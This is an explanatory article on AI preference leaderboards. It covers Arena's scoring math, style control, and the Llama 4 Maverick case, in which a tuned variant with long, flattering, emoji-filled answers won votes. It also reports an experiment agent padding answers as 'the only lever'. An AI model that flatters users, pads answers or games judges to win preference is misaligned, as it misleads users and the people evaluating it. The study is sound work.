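# AI models tuned to the tastes of leaderboard voters and automatic judges

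## How preference leaderboards rank models

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models using judgments of which of two answers is better. On some leaderboards, members of the public type a question, read two anonymous answers and vote, while on others a language model judges the answers. The largest with human voters is Arena. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traces to a collaboration of five universities. The leaderboard was renamed LMArena in 2025 and Arena in January 2026, and a company also called Arena now runs it. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

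Developers watch these rankings and also train their models on preference judgments. A model can therefore climb because its answers have improved or because they better suit the tastes of voters or automatic judges. Answers that suit those tastes may be longer, use more headings and bold type, sound more cheerful, or flatter the user. Some developers have submitted or released models that seem to rank well partly because of such traits.

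### Why fixed-answer tests fell short

The older way to compare language models is to give them a test with an answer key. MMLU, a widely used one, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Such tests are easy to mark and repeat. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the platform, identifies three limitations. The questions are not open-ended, although people ask chatbots for open-ended work such as letters, plans and explanations. The questions also stay the same for years, so copies of them end up in training data. Finally, many harder tasks have no single right answer, so nobody can write an answer key for them.

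In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) illustrated the problem by asking two models what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. One was LLaMA-13B, which had learned only to continue text, and the other was Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations. Both answered correctly. When then asked for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life, LLaMA repeated variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna wrote a tidy list about interest rates, inflation and jobs. The two models' MMLU scores are fairly close, at 47 and 52 out of 100, and give little indication of how differently they converse.

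In the example, Vicuna's first point is that bond purchases may raise interest rates, when they normally lower them. Zheng and colleagues do not mention this error, and GPT-4, acting as judge, called the answer accurate. Vicuna's reply was still the more useful of the two, but its fluency and layout evidently kept the judge from catching the mistake.

Cost also mattered. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 500 multiple-choice questions in GPQA, an expert-written test, cost more than $120,000 to produce. Arena's visitors supply fresh questions without payment, in exchange for free use of the models. A single ranked list is also easier for a buyer to use than a page of test scores, and companies use leaderboards to decide which model to deploy, according to *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

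### One battle, from prompt to vote

A battle begins when a visitor types a prompt. Arena doesn't suggest prompts, to keep the questions varied. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) observes that voters cannot go by a model's reputation because the vote is blind.

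Several rules keep the voting blind. Arena does not count votes cast after the names appear, according to its *FAQ*, and it draws a new pair after every vote. Chiang and colleagues also describe a keyword filter that drops conversations that mention a model or its maker by name. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it gets a public score, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

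Voters named a winner in 72.5% of the 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 that Jung and colleagues studied. The rest were ties or "both are bad". Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from people who came to chat with one model but had their session turned into a battle. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these voters favoured the answer on the left, so Arena now corrects for position when it calculates the scores.

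### From votes to scores

Arena ranks AI models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that turns records of wins and losses into scores. It doesn't use plain win rates because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Each AI model gets a single strength score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. If A's score is α and B's is β, that chance is 1 / (1 + e^(β − α)). A program then searches for the scores that make the full set of actual votes most probable.

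For the public leaderboard, Arena stretches these strengths onto a scale like the one chess players use. It multiplies each by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. With a and b as the Arena scores of the two models, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes, since 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56 and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits its own ratings in the same way and gives the same figure. It counts a tie or "both are bad" as half a win for each model.

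| Lead in Arena score | Expected share of votes for the higher model |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 52.9% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 150 points | 70.3% |

Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding 500 to every score would change none of them. The gaps also add up. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula gives A 76% of the votes against C, even if voters have never compared A and C. This allows one list to rank 427 models without votes on each of the roughly 91,000 possible pairs. Arena's default scores also include style control, an adjustment for length and formatting that LMSYS (2024) introduced, so the percentages apply to answers that are similar in both.

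The gaps at the top of the list are small. In November 2026 the first model had 1,527 points, the second 1,520 and the tenth 1,501. By the formula, the tenth would get about 46% of the votes against the first. If the tenth model had gained 20 points, or about three more votes in every hundred against an equal opponent, it would have been second. A trait that sways only a few voters could produce that gain if the style adjustment does not catch it.

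Chance can also affect a model's rank. Arena publishes a margin of error for every score, and its post *LMArena's Ranking Method* explains how these margins yield a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst place a model could plausibly hold. Anyone can run *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, on a public set of votes. In the example that comes with the code, Grok 4 placed third with 1,093 points, but its margin ran from 1,078 to 1,108 and overlapped with those of the models in second place and in fourth to eighth.

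### Leaderboards with an automatic judge

Human votes are too slow to collect for a developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a model in a week. Three well-known leaderboards instead use an automatic judge, a language model that compares or grades answers. In AlpacaEval, the judge sees an instruction and two answers, one from the model under test and one from a fixed baseline model, and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The average probability over 805 instructions is the model's win rate, and 50% means it is level with the baseline. MT-Bench usually grades each model on its own. GPT-4 grades the model's answers to both parts of 80 two-part questions out of 10, and the score is the average of the 160 grades. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts that Li and colleagues selected from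 200,000 typed by Arena's visitors. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's answer with a baseline's on a five-point scale, and repeats the comparison with the two answers in the opposite order. The ratings are used to calculate a win rate, and the test costs about $20 per model.

Automatic judges have weaknesses of their own, but the builders of these leaderboards meant them to reflect the same preferences as Arena. Li et al. and Dubois et al. both measured success by how closely their rankings matched Arena's. Dubois et al. called Arena a "silver standard", while granting that internet users may attend more to surface features than to facts. An automatic leaderboard that closely matches Arena will presumably share some of that bias.

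### The same judgments also train models

Preference judgments are used to train models as well as to rank them. Developers usually train a reward model on these judgments, then use its scores to train other models. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the preferred answer higher. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that the reward model scores each answer separately, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred. The chatbot then writes many answers, and training shifts it towards those that score well. This process uses the raters' choices but not their reasons, so if raters tend to choose answers with bold headings, bold headings will tend to raise the score, whether or not they helped anyone.

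When the raters whose judgments are used to train a model share a taste with the leaderboard's voters, that taste shapes both the training and the test. Arena gives developers conversations from its tests of their unreleased models. In the post *hello from lmarena*, it told visitors that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained".

Huang and colleagues ran this loop as an experiment in the autumn of 2026. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people compared the chatbots in blind battles. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it before people voted again. After adjustment for style, eight of the ten chatbots had narrowed their gap to a reference model from NVIDIA. Scores on standard benchmarks barely moved, and those changes were unrelated to the changes in the votes. The chatbot that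 gained most went from 207 points behind the reference model to 35 behind, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 508. Answers of 61 tokens may well have been too short to be useful, so some of that gain was probably real, but how much can't be determined from the votes alone.

### What counts as tuning for taste

A model can rise on a preference leaderboard by giving answers that are more correct, more complete or easier to follow, and voters often choose answers for these good reasons. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck a sample of battles, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up the facts. Voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the expert and the pair of models, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters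 making mistakes or missing factual errors.

Style can also win votes without better content. Jung and colleagues found that when only one of two models correctly answered a mathematics question with a definite answer, voters chose that model 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still named a winner in 56% of cases. They also named one in 79% of battles where the prompt was only a greeting, such as "hi there". Correctness cannot have decided the votes in those last two groups. Some of them may reflect a real difference in clarity, since a solution worked in numbered steps can be easier to learn from than a bare result, so good presentation cannot be cleanly separated from mere appeal.

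Leaked test questions are a separate problem because a model that saw them during training can recall the answers, which inflates its score on any fixed set of prompts, regardless of its style. Fraudulent votes are different too, because people or bots can vote for a model whatever it writes, without any change to the model. Chiang and colleagues tested a way to detect suspicious voters by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models.

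Tuning for taste means training a model, or choosing among versions of it, so that its style wins comparisons without its content getting better. The votes it attracts are sincere, and it works on questions the model has never seen. It can happen unintentionally, because a reward model can push a chatbot towards a winning style. It also takes little data. Zheng and colleagues trained a small LLaMA model on only about 3,000 good conversations. Its score on MT-Bench, which is graded by an automatic judge, rose from 2.7 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, rose from 35 to 37. A version trained on the full collection, with about 77 times as much text, reached 6.0 on MT-Bench and 47 on MMLU. Part of the MT-Bench gain is real improvement, because the original model could hardly hold a conversation. But the small set was enough for nearly all of that gain and only 2 of the 12 points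 gained on MMLU.

A developer's admission is the best evidence that it deliberately tuned a model to please voters or automatic judges, though the admission may not establish how many points the tuning added. If the developer submitted a different model from the one it released, the published score belongs to a model the public cannot use. Arena's policy treats this as grounds for removal until voters have tested the released version. Someone still has to compare the two models' answers to find out why they differ.

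Statistical patterns are the most common evidence about whether developers meant to exploit a leaderboard, and the weakest. Dubois and colleagues found one when they recalculated AlpacaEval's win rates as if every answer were as long as the baseline's. Commercial models, which often wrote shorter answers, mostly moved up, and the largest falls in rank were among open models trained on human preferences. They wrote only that this was consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. The same pattern would appear if those developers had trained on long answers for another reason, without looking at the leaderboard.

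## Llama 4 Maverick: the tested model was not the released one

In April 2025 Meta advertised a near-top Arena score for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, but the score belonged to a variant that Meta did not release. The version people could download ranked about thirty places lower when Arena's visitors voted on it. The case is unusually well documented because Meta's spokesperson and chief executive both talked about the variant, and Arena published a large sample of the variant's battles.

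### The announcement

Meta released two models on Saturday 5 April, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Maverick. Both are open-weight models, so anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the trained network and run it. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 17 billion of them at a time, which makes it cheap to run for its size. Meta claimed in its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), that Maverick had a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417" on Arena. ELO here means the Arena score.

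Maverick ranked second with 1,417 points, just under Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). It also ranked above GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* describes as much larger models. A developer who trusted the ranking would have concluded that a free, downloadable model was almost as good as the best closed one.

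Many careful readers took Maverick's score at face value. Simon Willison, who more or less reviews new models for a living, first reported in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Maverick was in second place. He added a correction after noticing that the model with that score was not the one Meta had released, and later told The Verge, "I'm kicking myself for not reading the small print."

Meta's wording made it easy to assume that the tested model was the released one. Its claim covers Maverick's cost and performance, but the performance figure comes from a different version. If that version writes much longer answers, each answer also costs more, since hosting companies charge by the token.

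### Two Mavericks

Some users noticed the difference before they knew the reason for it. When they compared Maverick's replies on Arena with those from copies hosted by other companies, the replies hardly seemed to come from the same model. The Arena replies were very long and full of emojis. Testers still saw a gap when they gave the hosted copies Meta's recommended system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), so a missing system prompt was probably not the cause.

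Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects (*Llama 4*, 2025) that the "experimental chat version" on Arena was a different model from the released Maverick. He called the Arena version's character "juvenile" and thought the released model was quite smart, with a reasonable tone. Small print in Meta's launch materials described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality", which The Verge credits the news site TechCrunch with reporting first.

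Meta has given little idea of what that optimizing involved. Its announcement describes the final training of Maverick in general. The model first learned from a small set of example answers, then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring answers, on harder prompts. The last stage was a light round of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Meta wrote that the hard part was balancing reasoning, conversation and the handling of images. A developer could plausibly get a chattier variant by changing the data or rewards in any of these stages, but Meta did not explain in the announcement which of them it had changed, or how.

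### Arena publishes the battles

Arena responded two days after the launch, in a statement that Willison reproduced on 8 April. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant, listed on the leaderboard as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "a customized model to optimize for human ...". It also said Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena said it would update its rules and add the released Maverick to the leaderboard. It also published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles, with the prompts, both answers and the votes, on its page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Arena had published a similar collection for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the previous summer.

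As users had complained, Maverick's answers in the battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder took this as a sign that Meta had tuned the variant for the leaderboard. Beebom reported that Arena acknowledged style and tone were an important factor in the result.

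One much-repeated example of the variant's style is its reply to "what time is it?" A chatbot without access to a clock can say in one sentence that it doesn't know and suggest that the user check their device. According to Surge AI, the Arena version of Maverick gave several bulleted options, with bold type and emojis, and still did not answer the question. Surge AI sells human-labelled data to AI developers and is a harsh critic of Arena, so it had reason to pick a bad example. It also does not report a vote on this answer. If a voter did prefer it to a one-line reply, they can only have been rewarding friendliness or apparent effort, because the extra text contained nothing the user had asked for.

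A reader's comment on thezvi, the blog of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the answers more fully. The reader struggled to find one that did not open by praising the user, with a line such as "That's a very insightful question!" Simple questions often drew replies of a thousand words or more, with pointless numbered lists, a lot of unnecessary bold type and a run of lame jokes. The actual answer might come only after 500 words. The reader guessed that this delay helped the model win, because voters would notice "4+4=9" in the first line but might miss the same mistake deep inside a long, cheerful reply.

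That guess fits what Chiang and colleagues found when they had experts recheck Arena votes. Much of the disagreement between experts and voters came from voters missing factual errors. Training on preference judgments can lengthen answers without anyone planning it, so the finding doesn't show that Meta lengthened them to hide mistakes.

Beebom's reporter also read the battles and was baffled that users consistently preferred wordy and often incorrect answers. Mowshowitz, in *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* (2025), found the winning answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad" and wondered whether people really prefer flattery and padding. Neither counted how many wins went to wrong answers. Both also knew which answer was Maverick's and had heard the complaints before reading, while the voters knew neither. Their impressions are good evidence of how the variant wrote, but much weaker evidence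 of how often it won with a false answer.

Surge AI gives two Arena votes in which a false answer beat a true one, though it does not identify the models. In one, about baking pans, the winning answer treated a round 9-inch pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, while the losing answer explained that they differ. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so swapping them would leave the user with nearly twice as much batter as the pan could hold, or about half as much. In the other, the winning answer put one of Dorothy's lines from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Surge AI thinks the winning answer about the pans looked more confident. That may be why it won, but an Arena vote doesn't include a reason, and a voter who didn't know the right answer could have chosen on almost any basis.

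### From second place to thirty-second

Arena added the released Maverick to its leaderboard within days. By 11 April people were sharing the result, and Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes one of them as saying the model ranked 32nd. Many of the models above it had been out for some time.

A snapshot of the leaderboard from that month had the released model at about 1,273 points, which is 144 below the variant. The formula behind the Arena score turns that gap into an expected share of votes:

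P(variant beats released model) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−144/400)) ≈ 1 / (1 + 0.437) ≈ 0.70

If the two Mavericks had met in blind battles, the variant should have won about 70% of the votes. The scores' margins of error make little difference, since a gap ten points smaller or larger would give a share of 68% or 71%. Both scores predate Arena's decision to adjust for style by default, so the 70% includes any effect of length, bold type and emojis on the votes.

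Seventy per cent is a big advantage for a change in final training alone. Some of it may have been deserved, if training for conversation also made the variant better at following what a user wants. The Decoder noted that the variant dropped only from second place to fifth when Arena adjusted for length and formatting, so those traits may not account for the whole gap. Tone and better content could each explain part of the rest.

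The low rank doesn't prove that the released model was poor, either. The Decoder pointed out that the differences between neighbouring models were often marginal, and that the same leaderboard placed the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that many programmers relied on. Maverick scored 49 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from seven standard tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point behind GPT-4o. But it did badly on a test of understanding long stories, run by the fiction site Fiction.live. It answered 28% of questions correctly when the text reached 120,000 tokens, against 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

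The variant has no such record. Meta had not released it, so outsiders could not easily run the same tests on it to see whether it was also better at mathematics or coding, or worse. Lambert had seen many open models climb on Arena while losing those skills and suspected the same of this one, but had no measurements of it. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because there was no way to use the model that had received it.

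### Meta's defence

Meta did not deny that the two models were different. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge by email that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", and described the Arena model as a chat-optimized version that Meta had experimented with and that "also performs well" on Arena. Gabriel added that Meta had now released its open version and looked forward to seeing how developers would customize it.

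This defence has some merit. Meta did call the model an experimental chat version in its announcement. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the company's head of generative AI, used the same phrase in a launch post that Willison reproduced, and the model's name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". The Verge and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* both say that Meta broke no explicit rule, although the heise headline accuses it of cheating. Testing variants was also normal, at least for Meta, which had run 27 unreleased ones on Arena in the lead-up to the launch.

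Meta's disclosure was weak because it relied on the word "experimental", which in software usually means an early build of the product that people will eventually get. The date in the variant's name, apparently 26 March, would have encouraged that reading, as it was only ten days before the release. heise online notes that Meta labelled the model experimental but did not label it as different from the released one. Developers choosing a model needed to know about that difference. Even someone as attentive as Willison missed it, which suggests that the disclosure was inadequate. The 1,417 figure still needs explaining. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical overview of the models, reports it with a warning that the version on the leaderboard was not the public release.

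Gabriel's description also left Meta's motive unclear. Meta runs chat products, so it might have tuned the model for pleasant conversation and found afterwards that it did well on Arena. The word "also" in Gabriel's statement suggests this. Arena described the model as customized "to optimize for human preference", but that doesn't establish the motive, because nearly every chatbot developer trains on human preferences in some form.

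### The accusation about test questions

A second, more serious charge spread over the same weekend, and many people confused the two. An anonymous poster on 1Point3Acres, a forum popular with Chinese speakers in North America, claimed to be resigning from Meta. According to the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the poster alleged that Meta's leadership was worried that the model was falling behind and had suggested mixing test questions from various benchmarks into the model's final training.

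Al-Dahle denied it on X, writing that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He said the uneven quality people were seeing came from hosting companies that had not yet got the new models running properly, and that this would take several days to fix.

Nobody has produced evidence for the anonymous post, and Mowshowitz, who was scathing about the release, thought the accusation was probably false. Mowshowitz added that a developer training on more than 22 trillion tokens of text has to work hard to keep test questions from getting in by accident. Some of the poor early results were due to a grading error by Artificial Analysis, which had marked multiple-choice answers wrong when they came in the form "The best answer is A". Once it accepted that wording, Scout's score on its index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50.

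None of this is relevant to the Arena score, since Arena has no answer key to memorize. Al-Dahle's explanation doesn't account for the score either. Badly configured hosting could make a released model look worse than it was, but the Maverick on Arena was a different model from the one on Hugging Face.

### What Zuckerberg and LeCun said later

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more direct about the variant than Gabriel had been, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Willison quoted on 1 May 2025. Zuckerberg argued that many public benchmarks are easy to game, and that Arena in particular leans towards uses that ordinary people don't have for Meta's products. He said Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, was a great model but was nowhere near the top. He admitted that it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the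 top", while the released version had "no tuning for that at all" and so ranked lower.

Zuckerberg's remark is the best evidence of intent in the case. Gabriel said the variant was built for chat and also happened to do well on Arena. Zuckerberg described tuning by where it could place a model on the leaderboard, and said the released model ranked lower because it had not been tuned that way. His remark also shows that Meta did not regard the high score as a sign of a better model, although it had put that score in the opening summary of its announcement less than a month earlier.

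Zuckerberg did not say what the tuning consisted of. The remark does not establish that the team set out to add emojis, length or praise, or that it trained on data from Arena. Those traits are visible in the answers, but attributing them to the tuning is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The statement that the released model had no tuning "for that" means only that it lacked the extra tuning for Arena. Meta's own announcement describes training Maverick on pairs of better and worse answers, so the released model had certainly learned from preferences of some kind.

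The other remark came from Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, who was leaving to start a company. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Suppose one variant scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and another scores 65 and 75. A developer who publishes 80 and 75 under a single name reports two true scores but misleads readers, because neither variant achieved both.

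LeCun's remark carries weight because he was a senior insider with no obvious reason to protect the release. But he was leaving Meta, and Al-Dahle's group, not his, had built Llama 4. He was talking about switching models between benchmarks, not about style, so his remark doesn't show that Meta added emojis or flattery to win votes. It doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial either, since Meta could pick the best variant for each test without training any of them on the questions.

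It is also unclear how far the practice went. Using one version for Arena and another for everything else would already count as using different models for different benchmarks, so LeCun may have been describing only what the public knew by then. When Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta had later admitted to using specialized, unreleased versions of the model, each fine-tuned for particular tasks, to raise its scores on them. In the spring of 2025, Gabriel and Zuckerberg had acknowledged only one tuned version, used on one leaderboard.

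## How much style is worth in votes

In August 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's strongest model. Claude 3 Opus, a much larger model than GPT-4o mini, was sixteenth. Many users found these rankings hard to reconcile with their own experience of the models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested one explanation, that GPT-4o mini was winning votes through long and well-formatted answers. Its method, style control, estimates how much length and formatting sway voters, then recalculates every score as if the two answers in each battle had the same length and formatting.

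### Adding style to the vote model

The ordinary Arena calculation predicts votes only from the difference between two models' strengths, α − β. Style control adds four terms for the differences between the two answers in length (in tokens) and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists.

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each z measures one difference between the answers, and its coefficient γ measures how strongly votes follow that difference. The program fits the models' strengths and the coefficients to the votes at the same time. Each model has its own strength, but all models share the same four coefficients.

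The program can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because no model writes the longer answer every time. Suppose two models meet in 1,000 battles, and the first writes the longer answer in half of them. If it wins 60% of those and 50% of the rest, its strength can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both halves. So the length coefficient doesn't simply reflect a tendency of better models to write more.

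LMSYS measures the difference in length as a share of the two lengths combined:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This formula gives 0.02 for 520 tokens against 500 but 0.33 for 40 against 20, because twenty extra tokens are more noticeable in a short answer. The three formatting counts go through the same formula. Huang and colleagues, who followed Arena's implementation in their own experiment, then standardize each ratio over all the battles, in practice by dividing it by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. They also remove blocks of code before counting headers and bold type, presumably because code uses some of the same symbols.

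After this scaling, LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. Multiplying a coefficient by about 174 converts it to Arena points. Being one standard deviation longer than the competing answer is equivalent to a 43-point lead, enough to win 56% of votes between equal models. The same difference in lists is worth about five points, in headers four and in bold type three.

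### A 600-token answer against a 200-token one

Take two equally strong models whose answers have the same formatting, one 600 tokens long and the other 200. The length ratio is 400/800, or 0.5. To get z, this has to be divided by the standard deviation, which depends on the set of battles and which LMSYS did not print in its post. If it is 0.35, then z is 1.43, and multiplying by 0.249 gives 0.36. The longer answer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.36), or 59%. The result is not very sensitive to the assumption:

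| Assumed standard deviation | Chance that the longer answer wins | Equivalent lead in Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 87 points |
| 0.35 | 59% | 62 points |
| 0.50 | 56% | 43 points |

Even 43 points is more than the 26 that separated first place from tenth in November 2026. Few models write three times as much as all their rivals, but a smaller difference can matter too. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, compared about 242,000 Arena battles from two periods and found that the average answer grew from 563 tokens in the summer of 2024 to 995 in the spring and summer of 2025. No developer gains an advantage when all of them lengthen their answers, but a model that still wrote 563 tokens against opponents writing 995 would lose about 34 points, on the middle assumption in the table.

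### What moved in 2024

LMSYS ran the regression with length alone, with formatting alone, and with both. Models can share a rank if their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
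| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall after the full adjustment and moved from fourth to third on the harder prompts.

Length has by far the largest coefficient, but adjusting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus by only two places, while adjusting for formatting alone raised it by eight. A model's gain depends on both the coefficient and how much its style differs from its rivals', so Opus may have written answers of fairly normal length with unusually little formatting. The formatting coefficients are also larger when length is left out. The coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111 because answers with many lists tend to be long, so it then includes some of the effect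 of length.

Style therefore explains part of the 2024 puzzle. Adjusting for style separated GPT-4o mini from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been level with it, but even after the full adjustment GPT-4o mini was only one place below Claude 3 Opus. Either the small model was that good at what Arena's visitors asked for, or they liked its answers for reasons the four features did not capture.

### Emojis and tone

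Chatbots had become more cheerful by 2025. Caoui found emojis in 2% of answers from summer 2024 and 15% of those from spring and summer 2025, while the share with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18%. In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues added both traits to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and called the adjustment sentiment control. They counted emojis and used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to rate the tone of each chatbot's side of the conversation on a five-step scale, where "very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful and "neutral" meant calm and factual.

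| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold type | 0.014 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |

Voters favored very positive answers, which beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult.

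A 64% win rate corresponds to a 100-point lead, but most of that lead probably does not come from tone. These win rates are simple counts, not adjusted for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. If the stronger models of early 2025 were also more cheerful, their cheerful answers would have won often even if voters didn't care about tone. The regression adjusts for both model and length, and its tone coefficients are small compared with the one for length.

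The emoji coefficient is slightly negative but close to zero. Emojis were the most conspicuous feature of the experimental Maverick's answers, and Surge AI lists them, along with length and heavy formatting, among the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that emojis did not themselves win votes. The models that used them had been tuned for a chatty style, and won through other traits of that style, above all length and perhaps enthusiasm. A developer could presumably have removed the emojis from such a model's answers and kept nearly all of its votes.

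The model that labelled the tone could see the emojis and may well have rated some answers as very positive because of them. If so, the regression would attribute part of the emojis' effect to tone. Chen and colleagues also ran the regression without length and formatting, and the emoji coefficient stayed at −0.005, but that version still included tone. They did not report a version with emojis alone.

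Adjusting for all of these features at once lowered the ranks of xAI's Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose style was plainer. Length may account for much of this change, since Maverick had already fallen to fifth under the original adjustment.

### Newer estimates

The coefficients changed little between August 2024 and April 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, calls them fairly stable. LMArena released it with 140,000 conversations and the token and formatting counts for each, so outsiders could repeat the calculation.

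Huang and colleagues estimated the same four coefficients in autumn 2026 from votes on the chatbots that their AI agents had trained. They ran two rounds of voting. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
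| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The ranges are wide because the first round had only 795 usable votes and the second had 1,096. Both length estimates are compatible with Arena's. The clearest difference from Arena is that lists mattered more to these voters in both rounds. Some of them voted at a machine learning conference and the rest online, so they may not resemble Arena's usual visitors. The effect of bold type was inconsistent between rounds and doesn't support a firm conclusion.

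Among votes that named a winner in the first round, the longer answer won 72%. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. One of the agents, given the votes on its own chatbot, concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed the chatbot's instructions and training answers to make it write more. Other agents' results contradict this. The chatbot trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points on the reference model with answers of about the same length as before, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its typical answer from 519 tokens to 305 and kept its place.

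In this experiment, NVIDIA's reference model led the lowest-rated chatbot, which gave very short answers, by 386 points in the first round. Style control reduced that lead to 207 points. The adjustment raises the scores of models that give brief answers, whether the brevity made those answers better or worse.

### What the adjustment misses

LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, using the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression attributes the whole advantage of longer answers to their length, so a model that shows its working loses points it had earned. Comparing answers from the same pair of models doesn't solve this, because a model may write more on the prompts where it has more useful content to give.

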